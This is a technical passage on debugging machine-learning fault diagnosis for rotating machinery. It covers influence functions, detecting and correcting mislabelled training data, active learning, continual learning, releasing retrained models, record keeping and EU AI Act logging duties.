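
### Influence functions

The direct way to measure a training window's effect on a diagnosis is to remove the window, retrain the network and diagnose the case again. Testing each of 50,000 windows this way would take 50,000 training runs. Influence functions estimate the result from the trained network, without retraining it. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to deep learning.

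The estimate uses the loss $L$, the measure of error that training reduces. For a training example $z$ and a case $x$, the influence is

$$I(z, x) = -\nabla L(x)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The calculation has three parts:

1. $\nabla L(z)$, the gradient, contains the slope of the training example's loss for each weight in the network. It measures how strongly the example pulls on each weight.
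2. $H$, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the average training loss. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ reduces the effect of a pull that the rest of the training data resist.
3. $\nabla L(x)$ converts the resulting change in the weights into a change in the loss on the case.

A positive influence means that giving the example more weight would increase the loss on the case, so the example is harmful, while a negative influence means it is helpful. Removing one of $n$ training examples is the same as reducing its weight by $1/n$, so the estimated change in the loss is $-I(z,x)/n$.

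The Hessian is too large to compute directly for most networks. With a million weights, it has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang therefore calculate the product $H^{-1}\nabla L(x)$ without building the matrix. They do this once for each case and then combine the result with the gradient of every training example.

They also compared influence with a search for the nearest training examples by raw pixels, using a simple classifier of handwritten ones and sevens. Many of the training images that made the classifier worse at recognising a seven were themselves sevens, which the search could not reveal. In another test, some of the training images that most helped a network recognise a fish were of dogs, so an influential example can look nothing like the case being diagnosed.

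### An estimate checked by hand

Suppose a system represents a fault class by the average of one feature. The training examples have values of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 3.0, and the last is a mislabelled example of a different fault. The average is 1.5, but it would be 1.0 without the mislabelled example.

To estimate this change, let the loss of each example be half its squared distance from the centre. The gradient for the wrong example is 1.5 − 3.0 = −1.5, and the Hessian is 1. Giving the example more weight therefore moves the centre up at a rate of 1.5. Removing it reduces its weight by a quarter, so the estimated centre is

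$$1.5 - \frac{1.5}{4} = 1.125$$

The estimate has the right direction but is only three-quarters of the true change. The formula uses the slope with all four examples included, but once one is removed, the remaining three resist the change less than all four did.

The next table gives the effect on a new case with a value of 1.0, whose loss is 0.125 before any removal.

| Training value removed | Influence on the case | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
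|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.35 | +0.088 | +0.144 |
| 1.0 | −0.25 | +0.063 | +0.097 |
| 1.2 | −0.15 | +0.038 | +0.055 |
| 3.0 | +0.75 | −0.188 | −0.125 |

The estimates rank the examples correctly, and only the wrong one is harmful. But their sizes are inaccurate. The estimate for the wrong example implies a loss below zero, which is impossible. A nearest-example search would have listed the wrong example last, because it is the furthest from the case.

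The gap grows with the share of the data removed. With one wrong example among 1,000, the estimated shift in the centre would be only 0.1 percent too small. If 250 of the 1,000 had the value 3.0 and the rest averaged 1.0, adding up the influences of those 250 would again give 1.125 instead of 1.0. This matters for machine data because one mislabelled recording can supply a large share of the windows for a rare fault.

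### Comparing the estimates with retraining

In a neural network, the estimates have further sources of error. The loss is not a simple curve, training often stops before reaching a minimum, and the software only approximates the Hessian.

Koh and Liang tested their estimates on handwritten digits. For a simple classifier trained on 55,000 images, the estimates closely matched the effects of removing single images and retraining. For a small convolutional network (2,616 weights) whose training had not fully converged, the estimated and actual effects had a correlation of 0.86 across the 100 most influential images for one misclassified digit. Retraining started from the network's existing weights, which avoided variation from a new random start.

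Zhu and Cangelosi later found weaker agreement using larger networks and a harder test (*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, 2025). They retrained each network on 100 random halves of the training data and compared its outputs with those the influence scores predicted. The rank correlation was 0.50 for handwritten digits and 0.43 for photographs of food, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These figures aren't directly comparable with 0.86, because removing half the data is a much larger change than removing one image. But the test is relevant to a team that suspects a whole batch of recordings, because that team also has to estimate the effect of a large change.

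Other work identifies conditions that make the estimates worse. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) reports that ordinary influence functions are less accurate for models with very many weights, and proposes a corrected version. Vibration data is often noisy, and the method in *Integrated Influence* (2025) outperformed influence functions by a wider margin as noise in the training data increased. When there was little noise, the two performed about equally well.

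A team can use influence scores to choose a few suspect recordings and then check them in four steps:

1. Retrain the network several times on all the data, from different random starting weights.
2. Retrain it the same number of times without the suspect recordings.
3. Retrain it again without an equal number of randomly chosen recordings from the same class.
4. Compare the results for the wrong case and for other cases like it.

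Suppose the average probability of an outer-race fault for the motor window is 0.46 with all the data, 0.81 without the suspect recordings and 0.48 without the randomly chosen ones. If individual runs vary by only a few percentage points, the suspect recordings contributed to the error. A single run of each kind would not be enough, because Baddou and colleagues found that results can vary widely with the random start.

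Retraining can confirm that a recording affected the diagnosis, but it can't explain why. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed all sentences with a chosen property, such as a grammatical pattern or a particular fact, from the training data of language models. They used retraining to confirm that the model had learned the property from those sentences, then tested whether influence functions identified the same ones. The influential sentences were relevant on average, but they didn't always have the property. Earlier work they review found that a keyword search was better than influence functions at retrieving sentences that supported a fact.

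The training windows that most influenced a ball-fault error might share its shaft speed or sensor but have nothing to do with ball faults, so the engineer still has to examine each recording before calling it defective.

### Finding wrong labels

Self-influence is the influence of a training example on its own loss, $I(z,z)$. An example with a wrong label often has a large self-influence because the other examples don't support that label, so the network fits it only by training on the example itself. In the worked example, the size of the self-influence is 2.25 for the wrong value of 3.0 and at most 0.49 for the others.

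The self-influence score needs no separate test cases, so a team can use it to audit the training data before any error occurs. Koh and Liang changed the labels of 10 percent of the 4,147 emails in a spam filter's training data. Checking emails in order of self-influence found the wrong labels faster than checking them in order of highest loss or at random. Zhu and Cangelosi ranked a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits the same way, without changing any labels. Of the top 20 images, 16 were ambiguous or had the wrong label.

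The score works less well when the errors are concentrated. Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, compared self-influence with three scores based on each example's influence on validation data, using three image datasets and three tables of measurements. Their influence estimate uses gradients from several stages of training instead of the Hessian, so a plant that wants to use it must save the network's weights during training.

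Self-influence was the best of the four scores when the wrong labels were spread evenly over the classes. It did worse when there were few wrong labels, and much worse when they affected only one class. The test was easier than a real audit because Myrtakis and colleagues used the known number of errors to set the cutoff.

Wrong labels in a plant are likely to occur in groups, since one mistake can mislabel every window in a recording. In the worked example, if three examples rather than one have the wrong value of 3.0, the class centre moves to 2.0. Each wrong example then has a self-influence of 1.0, while the correct example at 0.8 has 1.44. An auditor who checked the examples with the highest self-influence first would therefore start with a correct one. Calculating the effect of removing a whole recording would be safer than ranking its windows separately.

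Another option is to measure how much each training example contributed to known errors. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, trained a network to distinguish handwritten fours from nines after relabelling 20 percent of the nines as fours. They then averaged each training image's influence over all the test images that the network got wrong. At one cutoff, they flagged almost 90 percent of the wrong labels (about 1,070) and 0.40 percent of the correct ones (about 42), so nearly every flagged image was mislabelled.

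This result is encouraging for errors in a single class, but the method depends on test cases with reliable labels. In a plant, these could come from faults that technicians confirmed by dismantling the machine. The relabelled images were also separate examples rather than near-copies from one recording.

The method worked much less well on chest X-rays, where the team changed 20 percent of the positive labels for one disease to negative. The wrong labels still tended to have higher scores, but the scores of correct and wrong labels overlapped more. For one misdiagnosed scan, three of the ten most harmful training images had wrong labels. Jørgensen and colleagues think this is more than would occur by chance, but if 20 percent of all the labels were wrong, ten random images would include three or more wrong labels about a third of the time. The team suggests that the images may have been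 too complex for the network, and that using only its last layer to calculate influence may have made the scores less reliable.

Influence can also reveal missing labels in continuous measurements. *TimeInf* (2024) adapts the method to time series, where neighbouring measurements depend on each other. In one public dataset, it found a clear anomaly about 1,000 time points long that had no anomaly label. This single example doesn't show how many missing labels the method would find.

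### Abnormal recordings with little influence

A bad recording is not always influential. Myrtakis and colleagues tested four influence scores on three kinds of abnormal training data: examples of a very rare class, images from an unrelated dataset, and images with artificial damage such as stripes. None of the scores reliably detected any of the three kinds.

The unrelated images show how a network can absorb bad data without much effect on the scores. The team gave these images one of the existing labels, and the networks learned to classify them with 100 percent accuracy. Similarly, a network could learn to classify the faint noise from a disconnected accelerometer as "healthy". Each of these recordings would reinforce the label on the others, and the network would fit them easily. Checks on the raw signal level are more likely to find them.

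Self-influence worked for the rare classes on a dataset with two classes, but almost never on datasets with more. It did better when the team used only scores from the start of training. On one dataset, scores from the first pass through the data identified all the rare examples for one type of network. On another dataset, the F1 score started at about 0.6. A plant would need to know in advance which stage of training to use, but these results don't provide a general rule.

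### Weighting recordings by reliability

In mechanical fault diagnosis, influence functions can also determine how much each training example counts. A designer first fits a simple statistical classifier, multinomial logistic regression, and uses influence functions to estimate each example's reliability. A convolutional network then trains on a weighted loss:

$$\text{weighted loss} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, L(z_i)$$

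where $a_i$ is the weight of example $i$. The designer can add class weights to prevent common conditions from dominating rare faults. Calculating influence is much cheaper for the simple classifier than for the network, and nobody has to inspect every recording.

The weights are only as reliable as the simple classifier they are based on. A correctly labelled recording of an early ball fault may conflict with most of the other examples because it is rare. Reducing its weight would make the network worse at detecting early ball faults. Weighting also doesn't identify why a recording conflicts with the others. A recording made through a damaged cable and one with a wrong label might receive the same low weight, although the first requires a repair and the second a correction to the records. Engineers should therefore inspect the recordings with the lowest weights, especially those of rare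 faults.

### Examples that nobody collected

Influence functions and nearest-example searches can only rank examples that are in the training data. If an error occurred because an example was missing, both methods still produce a list, and the recordings at the top may have nothing wrong with them.

In the worked example, the four influences on the new case add up to zero. This happens whenever a model is at the minimum of its average training loss, because the pulls of the training examples balance there. So unless every influence is zero, at least one example must appear harmful, whatever the real cause of the error.

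Suppose the training data contain recordings from this many different bearings:

| Condition | Bearings at 900 rpm | Bearings at 1,500 rpm |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 12 | 9 |
| Inner-race fault | 6 | 4 |
| Outer-race fault | 5 | 0 |
| Ball fault | 2 | 0 |
| Cage fault | 0 | 0 |

The network diagnoses an outer-race fault at 1,500 revolutions per minute as an inner-race fault. The most harmful examples could well be the four inner-race bearings at that speed, because they are the only damaged bearings in the training data at that speed. Their labels are correct, and removing them might fix this diagnosis but would also leave the network with no inner-race examples at 1,500. The real problem is that the training data has no outer-race faults at that speed, as the table shows.

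An engineer can sometimes use influence to find such a gap indirectly. Koh and Liang trained a classifier on hospital records to predict which patients would return within 30 days. The data originally included 24 children, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not, so three of the four who remained were returning patients. The classifier then made wrong predictions for many children in the test data.

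For one of these errors, the four children left in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The classifier's weights did not show the cause as clearly, because 14 of the 127 input features had a larger weight than the one that marked a patient as a child. The four records were accurate, but 20 others were missing, which caused the error. A person had to recognise that four children were too few and not typical.

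A cage fault is harder to trace because the table has no examples of it at either speed, so the most influential recordings would all come from other conditions. Evidence of the gap has to come from outside the training data, such as an inspection report that names a cracked cage or a maintenance history that lists faults the network has never been trained on. The team should then record the missing fault, speed and load as the cause of the wrong diagnosis, and leave the most influential recordings unchanged unless their signals or repair records show a defect.

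## Correcting the data and retraining

Retraining fixes only some of the causes that a trace can find. If a loose accelerometer caused the error, a new model would be just as likely to misread the next bad signal. Each cause needs its own remedy:

| Traced cause | Remedy | Until the remedy is in place |
|---|---|---|
| Failed sensor | Repair the sensor and mark its recordings as bad | Reject its signals before diagnosis |
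| New operating condition | Record known machine states at the missing speed or load | Defer every case outside the trained range |
| Missing fault class | Add the class | Keep deferring while only one or two machines have had the fault |
| Overlapping classes | Use a better sensor, or merge the classes | Keep deferring if the repairs differ |
| Wrong label | Correct the label on the whole recording | Leave the recording out of training |
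| Model defect | Fix the software or retrain | Return to an earlier model |

Engineers can merge two classes without retraining by adding their probabilities. The motor window had a probability of 0.50 for an inner-race fault and 0.47 for an outer-race fault, so the merged "race fault" class has 0.97. With a deferral threshold of 0.2, the system would defer the window before the merge but accept it afterwards. The log should still contain the two original probabilities for anyone who later wants to know which race failed.

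Sometimes it is best not to retrain the model. A single bearing with a cracked cage can supply thousands of data windows, but a network trained on them may learn to recognise that bearing instead of the crack. Referring such cases to engineers takes some of their time until more bearings with cracked cages turn up.

### Correcting wrong labels

Many wrong labels come from the rules used to assign them. *Improving Generalization of Deep Fault Detection Models* (2020) gives the example of counting a machine as healthy for a fixed time after maintenance. If a badly fitted bearing is damaged within a week, a 30-day rule labels more than three weeks of recordings from the faulty machine as healthy.

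*Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) describes two kinds of automatic correction. One gives a recording the most common label among similar recordings. This assumes that similar recordings share a label, which is a weak assumption where classes overlap. The other uses the network's predictions from early in training, before it starts to memorise wrong labels. These predictions can change with each pass through the data, and so can the corrected labels.

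Two research teams have applied label correction to high-speed trains. Chen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Handling mislabeled data in fault diagnosis*, group recordings by similarity without using the labels, then look for labels that don't match the groups. They delete these labels, infer new ones from similar recordings and train a random forest on the corrected data. On data from a platform that connects real hardware to a simulated train, the method was more computationally efficient than several existing methods and had better accuracy, recall and F1 scores. *Label self-correction intelligent diagnosis method and embedded system for axle box bearings* (2025) uses several networks to separate reliable labels from suspect ones. Classifiers trained on the reliable labels then correct the rest.

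He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Label-Noise-Resistant Time-Series Classification With Self-Supervised Label Correction*, measured how much correction reduces a network's errors. For each training window, their method finds the 30 windows with the most similar features and counts how many have the same label. It converts this count into a confidence $w$ in the recorded label, and then trains on a blend:

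$$y^* = w\,\tilde{y} + (1-w)\,\hat{y}$$

Here $\tilde{y}$ is the recorded label and $\hat{y}$ the network's predicted probabilities. Suppose a window has the label "inner race" with a confidence of 0.1, and the network gives an outer-race fault a probability of 0.9 and an inner-race fault 0.1. The blended label is then 0.81 outer race and 0.19 inner race.

The simulated Tennessee Eastman plant had 22 conditions in this test. The team changed some of the training labels and left the test labels correct. Random errors moved a label to any other class, while systematic errors always moved it to the next class on the list. The full method adds a different network and extra training terms.

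| Wrong training labels | Test error, no correction (%) | Test error, same network with correction (%) | Test error, full method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 50% random | 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 70% random | 24.8 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 20% systematic | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 40% systematic | 28.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |

Random label errors do little harm at first because the right label stays the most common one. When half the labels are wrong at random, each of the 21 wrong classes gets only about 2.4 percent of a condition's windows, whereas with 40 percent systematic errors, all the wrong labels go to a single class.

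Correcting labels is harder in a plant than in this test. He and colleagues changed the labels one window at a time, and each window shared 49 of its 50 time steps with the next. A mislabelled window therefore had many near-copies with the right label. When a technician mislabels a whole recording, all its windows have the same wrong label, and the method would treat their agreement as evidence that the label is right. A plant could reduce this problem by comparing each recording only with recordings from other machines. The overlap between windows may also have caused data leakage in this test.

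*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a medical imaging example in which further training on corrected labels reduced test errors by 33.8 percent.

### Labelling recordings automatically

Similarity can also supply labels for recordings that have none. Karimi (2026), in *Automated labeling and abnormal detection based on kernel cluster local outlier factor*, links two recordings if each is among the other's nearest neighbours, and groups the linked recordings. The method discards groups that lie too far from the normal ones, then gives the unlabelled recordings in each remaining group the label of its labelled members.

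One test used 140 four-second recordings from a working wind turbine, a few of them labelled "driven-side fault". The method discarded six recordings, of which four were abnormal, with drifting or unstable signals, and two were good. The rest formed two groups that matched the maintenance records, which showed a bearing fault until July 2015 and a healthy machine after the repair. The labelling accuracy was 98.5 percent, which is what two errors in 136 recordings would give.

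On a pump test rig, the method found nine of the ten recordings made while someone struck the rig with a hammer, and it wrongly discarded two other recordings. It labelled 98.2 percent of the recordings correctly, compared with 60.5 percent for k-means, an older grouping method. These figures don't show how much training on these labels would improve a diagnostic network.

The method can't name a group that has no labelled members. In a gear experiment, none of the 44 recordings of broken teeth had a label, so an engineer would have to identify the fault. The engineer might need to examine only a few of the recordings to label all 44.

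### Discarding or tolerating suspect labels

A team can also discard suspect examples. *Robust fault detection in electrochemical energy storage systems under label noise* (He and Liu, 2025) describes a method that removes examples from sparse regions of the data, where wrong labels are more likely. In tests on batteries and transformer windings, the method worked best when the share removed was close to the true share of wrong labels, which a plant rarely knows. Rare faults also lie in sparse regions, so the method could delete the only correct examples of a ball fault.

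*A Unified Label Noise-Tolerant Framework of Deep Learning-Based Fault Diagnosis* (2024) uses a training loss with an upper limit, so that no single wrong label can have a very large effect. The paper includes a field test of the method on a high-speed-train component. The method avoids wrong corrections, but the label errors stay in the records and can mislead a later trace.

A plant can use any of these methods to produce a list of suspect recordings for engineers to check. An engineer should change a label only if the spectrum or the repair record supports the new one. If neither shows which label is correct, the engineer should remove the label and keep the recording in the archive.

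### Choosing which cases to label

Active learning means asking engineers to label the cases that should improve the model most. The software ranks the unlabelled cases, engineers label those at the top, the team retrains the model, and the cycle repeats. Ranking by total entropy can fill the list with noisy windows, from which the model would learn little. Ranking by mutual information is often better, although mutual information is an imperfect measure of what the model hasn't learned.

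The list also needs variety. If engineers can label 40 cases a week and receive the 40 with the highest scores, those cases might all come from one bearing on one afternoon. One case from each of 40 bearings would cover many more differences between machines.

Deferred cases may seem like a free source of labels, since engineers review them anyway, but they are a biased sample. In the earlier test of 10,000 cases, the system deferred 1,000:

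| True condition | Share of all cases (%) | Share of deferred cases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 94.0 | 78.0 |
| Inner-race fault | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| Outer-race fault | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| Ball fault | 1.0 | 6.0 |

A network trained only on the deferred cases would treat ball faults as six times as common as they are. It would also have no examples of the 30 ball faults that the system misdiagnosed without deferring, including 25 it classified as healthy. The new network could therefore repeat those errors with the same confidence.

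The training set should combine the original data, the deferred cases and a random sample of accepted ones. If engineers label one in 50 of the 9,000 accepted cases, they add 180 labels. The team must count each of these labels 50 times when estimating how common the faults are. On average, the sample would contain fewer than one of the 40 accepted ball faults, so the team also needs the findings from repairs and breakdowns.

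Engineers' labels can add another bias. Cases they mark "cannot tell" have no label to train on, so the hardest cases drop out of the training data. The team should keep these cases to test whether a new model still defers them to engineers.

### Adding a fault class

A new fault class needs a new output in the network's last layer. If the team then trains the network only on the new fault, the network may stop recognising the old ones. Training changes the weights that the old diagnoses depend on, and the new data contain no examples of the old faults to correct for this. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

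*Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence for Gear Fault Diagnosis in Motor Drives* (Sahoo, Wang and Blaabjerg, 2024) describes training a Bayesian network in steps on new gear faults. With three conditions (healthy, missing tooth and chipped tooth), the network diagnosed 98.5 percent of the test cases correctly, about the same as two ordinary networks (98.0 and 98.8 percent).

They then tested an off-centre gear, a fault absent from the training data. One ordinary network confidently diagnosed a missing tooth and the other a chipped tooth, while the Bayesian network's uncertainty rose sharply. A plant could use that rise to refer the fault to an engineer and collect examples for a new class. But the paper doesn't report accuracy after each class was added, so it doesn't show whether the network still recognised the old faults.

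Wei measured forgetting directly on a planetary gearbox. Training had four stages, each with healthy recordings and one new gear fault at a new speed. Most of the methods could keep only 100 examples from earlier stages to mix with the new data. The table gives the average accuracy across all four stages, measured after the last one.

| Training data at each stage | Average accuracy (%) | Total training time (seconds) |
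|---|---|---|
| New data only | 62.5 | 82 |
| New data and 100 random old examples | 93.1 | 180 |
| New data and 100 old examples, balanced by class | 89.8 | 181 |
| New data and 100 old examples, balanced by stage | 94.6 | 180 |
| The same, with healthy data aligned across speeds | 98.0 | 263 |
| All data from every stage, in one training run | 99.998 | 60 |

When trained only on new data, the network scored almost 100 percent on the last stage and about 50 percent on each earlier one. Half the windows in each stage were healthy, so it would score 50 percent on an earlier stage if it still classified those correctly but misclassified every old fault.

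Balancing by class failed because every stage added more healthy recordings. In one run, half the 100 stored examples were healthy and only five showed a broken sun gear, the central gear of the set. Balancing by stage kept about 25 examples for each speed. Wei's full method also trains the network to give healthy recordings similar features at every speed. This step needs careful tuning, because accuracy fell to 85.1 percent when its weight was a quarter of the best value.

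Forgetting was worse in a second test, which combined bearing faults with changes in both speed and load. Training only on new data reduced accuracy on the first stage to 6.3 percent, so the network must also have misdiagnosed most of the healthy windows from that stage. The full method averaged 98.0 percent with 200 stored examples, compared with 93.9 percent when the stored examples were chosen at random and 99.6 percent for training on all the data.

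These results favour retraining on everything if a plant has kept its recordings. In the gear test, all the training data took up only 131 megabytes. If training time grows in proportion to the data, retraining from scratch after each of the four stages would have taken about 150 seconds in total, less than the 263 seconds for the full method. A small set of stored examples is more useful when a company can't keep or share the old data. Each fault appeared at only one speed, so neither test shows whether the network would recognise an old fault at a new speed.

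*Continual learning for rotating machinery fault diagnosis* (2025) also tested training across changing conditions and reported an average accuracy of up to 89.0 percent. A balanced choice of stored examples almost eliminated forgetting (a score of 0.0027), but average accuracy was then 86.9 percent. Low forgetting alone is a poor reason to choose a model, because a model that forgets little may still not have learned enough.

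### Releasing the new model

A retrained model can correct the error that prompted the work and still make others worse. A plant can check for this in five steps:

1. Test the old and new models on a fixed set of past failures that neither has trained on.
2. Retest each old fault separately, at every speed and load in use.
3. Recompute the calibration temperature, the deferral threshold and any cutoffs for prediction sets.
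4. Run both models side by side while the plant acts only on the old one's diagnoses.
5. Switch to the new model, and keep the old one ready for use.

The first step creates a conflict, because the team also wants to train on the failures it has traced. If several bearings failed in the same way, the team can put some in the training data and the rest in the fixed set. If only one bearing failed that way, it can go into only one of them. The team should also add new failures to the fixed set over time, because a model chosen after many attempts on the same cases may do better on those cases than on future ones.

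For the second step, the team should list the cases that only the new model gets wrong. Suppose the old model gets 60 of 1,000 test cases wrong and the new one gets 40 wrong, having corrected 35 errors and added 15. If the 35 were false alarms and 12 of the 15 are missed faults, the new model is worse despite its higher accuracy. At the earlier costs of 2,000 for a false alarm and 50,000 for a missed fault, correcting the 35 false alarms saves 70,000, but the 12 missed faults cost 600,000.

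The old threshold may not suit the new model's scores. A threshold of 0.20 that accepted 90 percent of the old model's diagnoses might accept 97 percent of a more confident new model's, even if they are no better. The team should set the new threshold using validation machines, including some with any new fault class.

Running both models side by side takes engineers' time. If the models disagree on 1 percent of 9,600 daily diagnoses, engineers have 96 cases to review each day, which takes 24 hours at 15 minutes per case. They could instead review one case per machine and a random sample of the rest. If the company has only two bearing faults a month, a short trial won't show which model detects more of them. The team can also test both models on archived fault recordings that were not used in training.

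Returning to the old model requires its signal-preparation software, class list, temperature and threshold as well as its weights. The plant should store these together and practise the switch. It should also decide in advance what would trigger a return, such as a confirmed fault that the new model missed and the old one detected.

### Records for later tracing

The next trace will depend on what the plant records now:

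| Record | Contents | Use in a later trace |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Identity, position, calibration, repairs and replacements | Distinguishing a sensor fault from machine damage |
| Signal | Raw recording, sampling rate, time, speed and load | Recalculating the spectrum and checking the operating condition |
| Machine | Bearing identity, dimensions and repair history | Calculating fault frequencies and keeping test bearings out of training |
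| Label | Every past and present value, with its author, date and evidence | Finding and undoing a wrong correction |
| Training | Data version and split, software version, random start and saved weights | Repeating the training and estimating influence |
| Diagnosis | Model version, probabilities, uncertainty score, threshold and action taken | Reconstructing why the system accepted or deferred the case |
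| Review | First opinion, final finding and result of any inspection | Measuring the engineer's accuracy |

Raw signals take up the most space. A sensor that records 12,000 samples a second at two bytes each produces about 2 gigabytes a day, or more than 800 gigabytes a day for 400 machines. Keeping only ten seconds of signal for each hourly diagnosis reduces the total to 2.3 gigabytes a day, and ten seconds is long enough for an envelope spectrum. The plant can keep longer recordings for deferred cases and confirmed faults.

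### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, makes some of these records compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires such systems to log events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the providers and users who control the logs to keep them for at least six months. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, override its output and stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much.

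The Act doesn't list machine fault diagnosis as a high-risk use in itself. A diagnostic system can be high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, or in certain other infrastructure. It can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws the Act lists. A system that only helps a factory schedule bearing replacements usually falls outside both groups, but one that protects people by shutting down a damaged generator at a power station could be high-risk.

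The Act's articles on logging and oversight don't apply directly to railway equipment covered by the EU's rail interoperability law, but the European Commission must take their requirements into account when it writes certain future railway rules.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, including infrastructure, and on 2 August 2027 for safety components of products. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. A company should check the current consolidated text for the dates in force. Systems on the market before the start date generally come under these duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so the company should also check whether a planned retraining counts as such a change.
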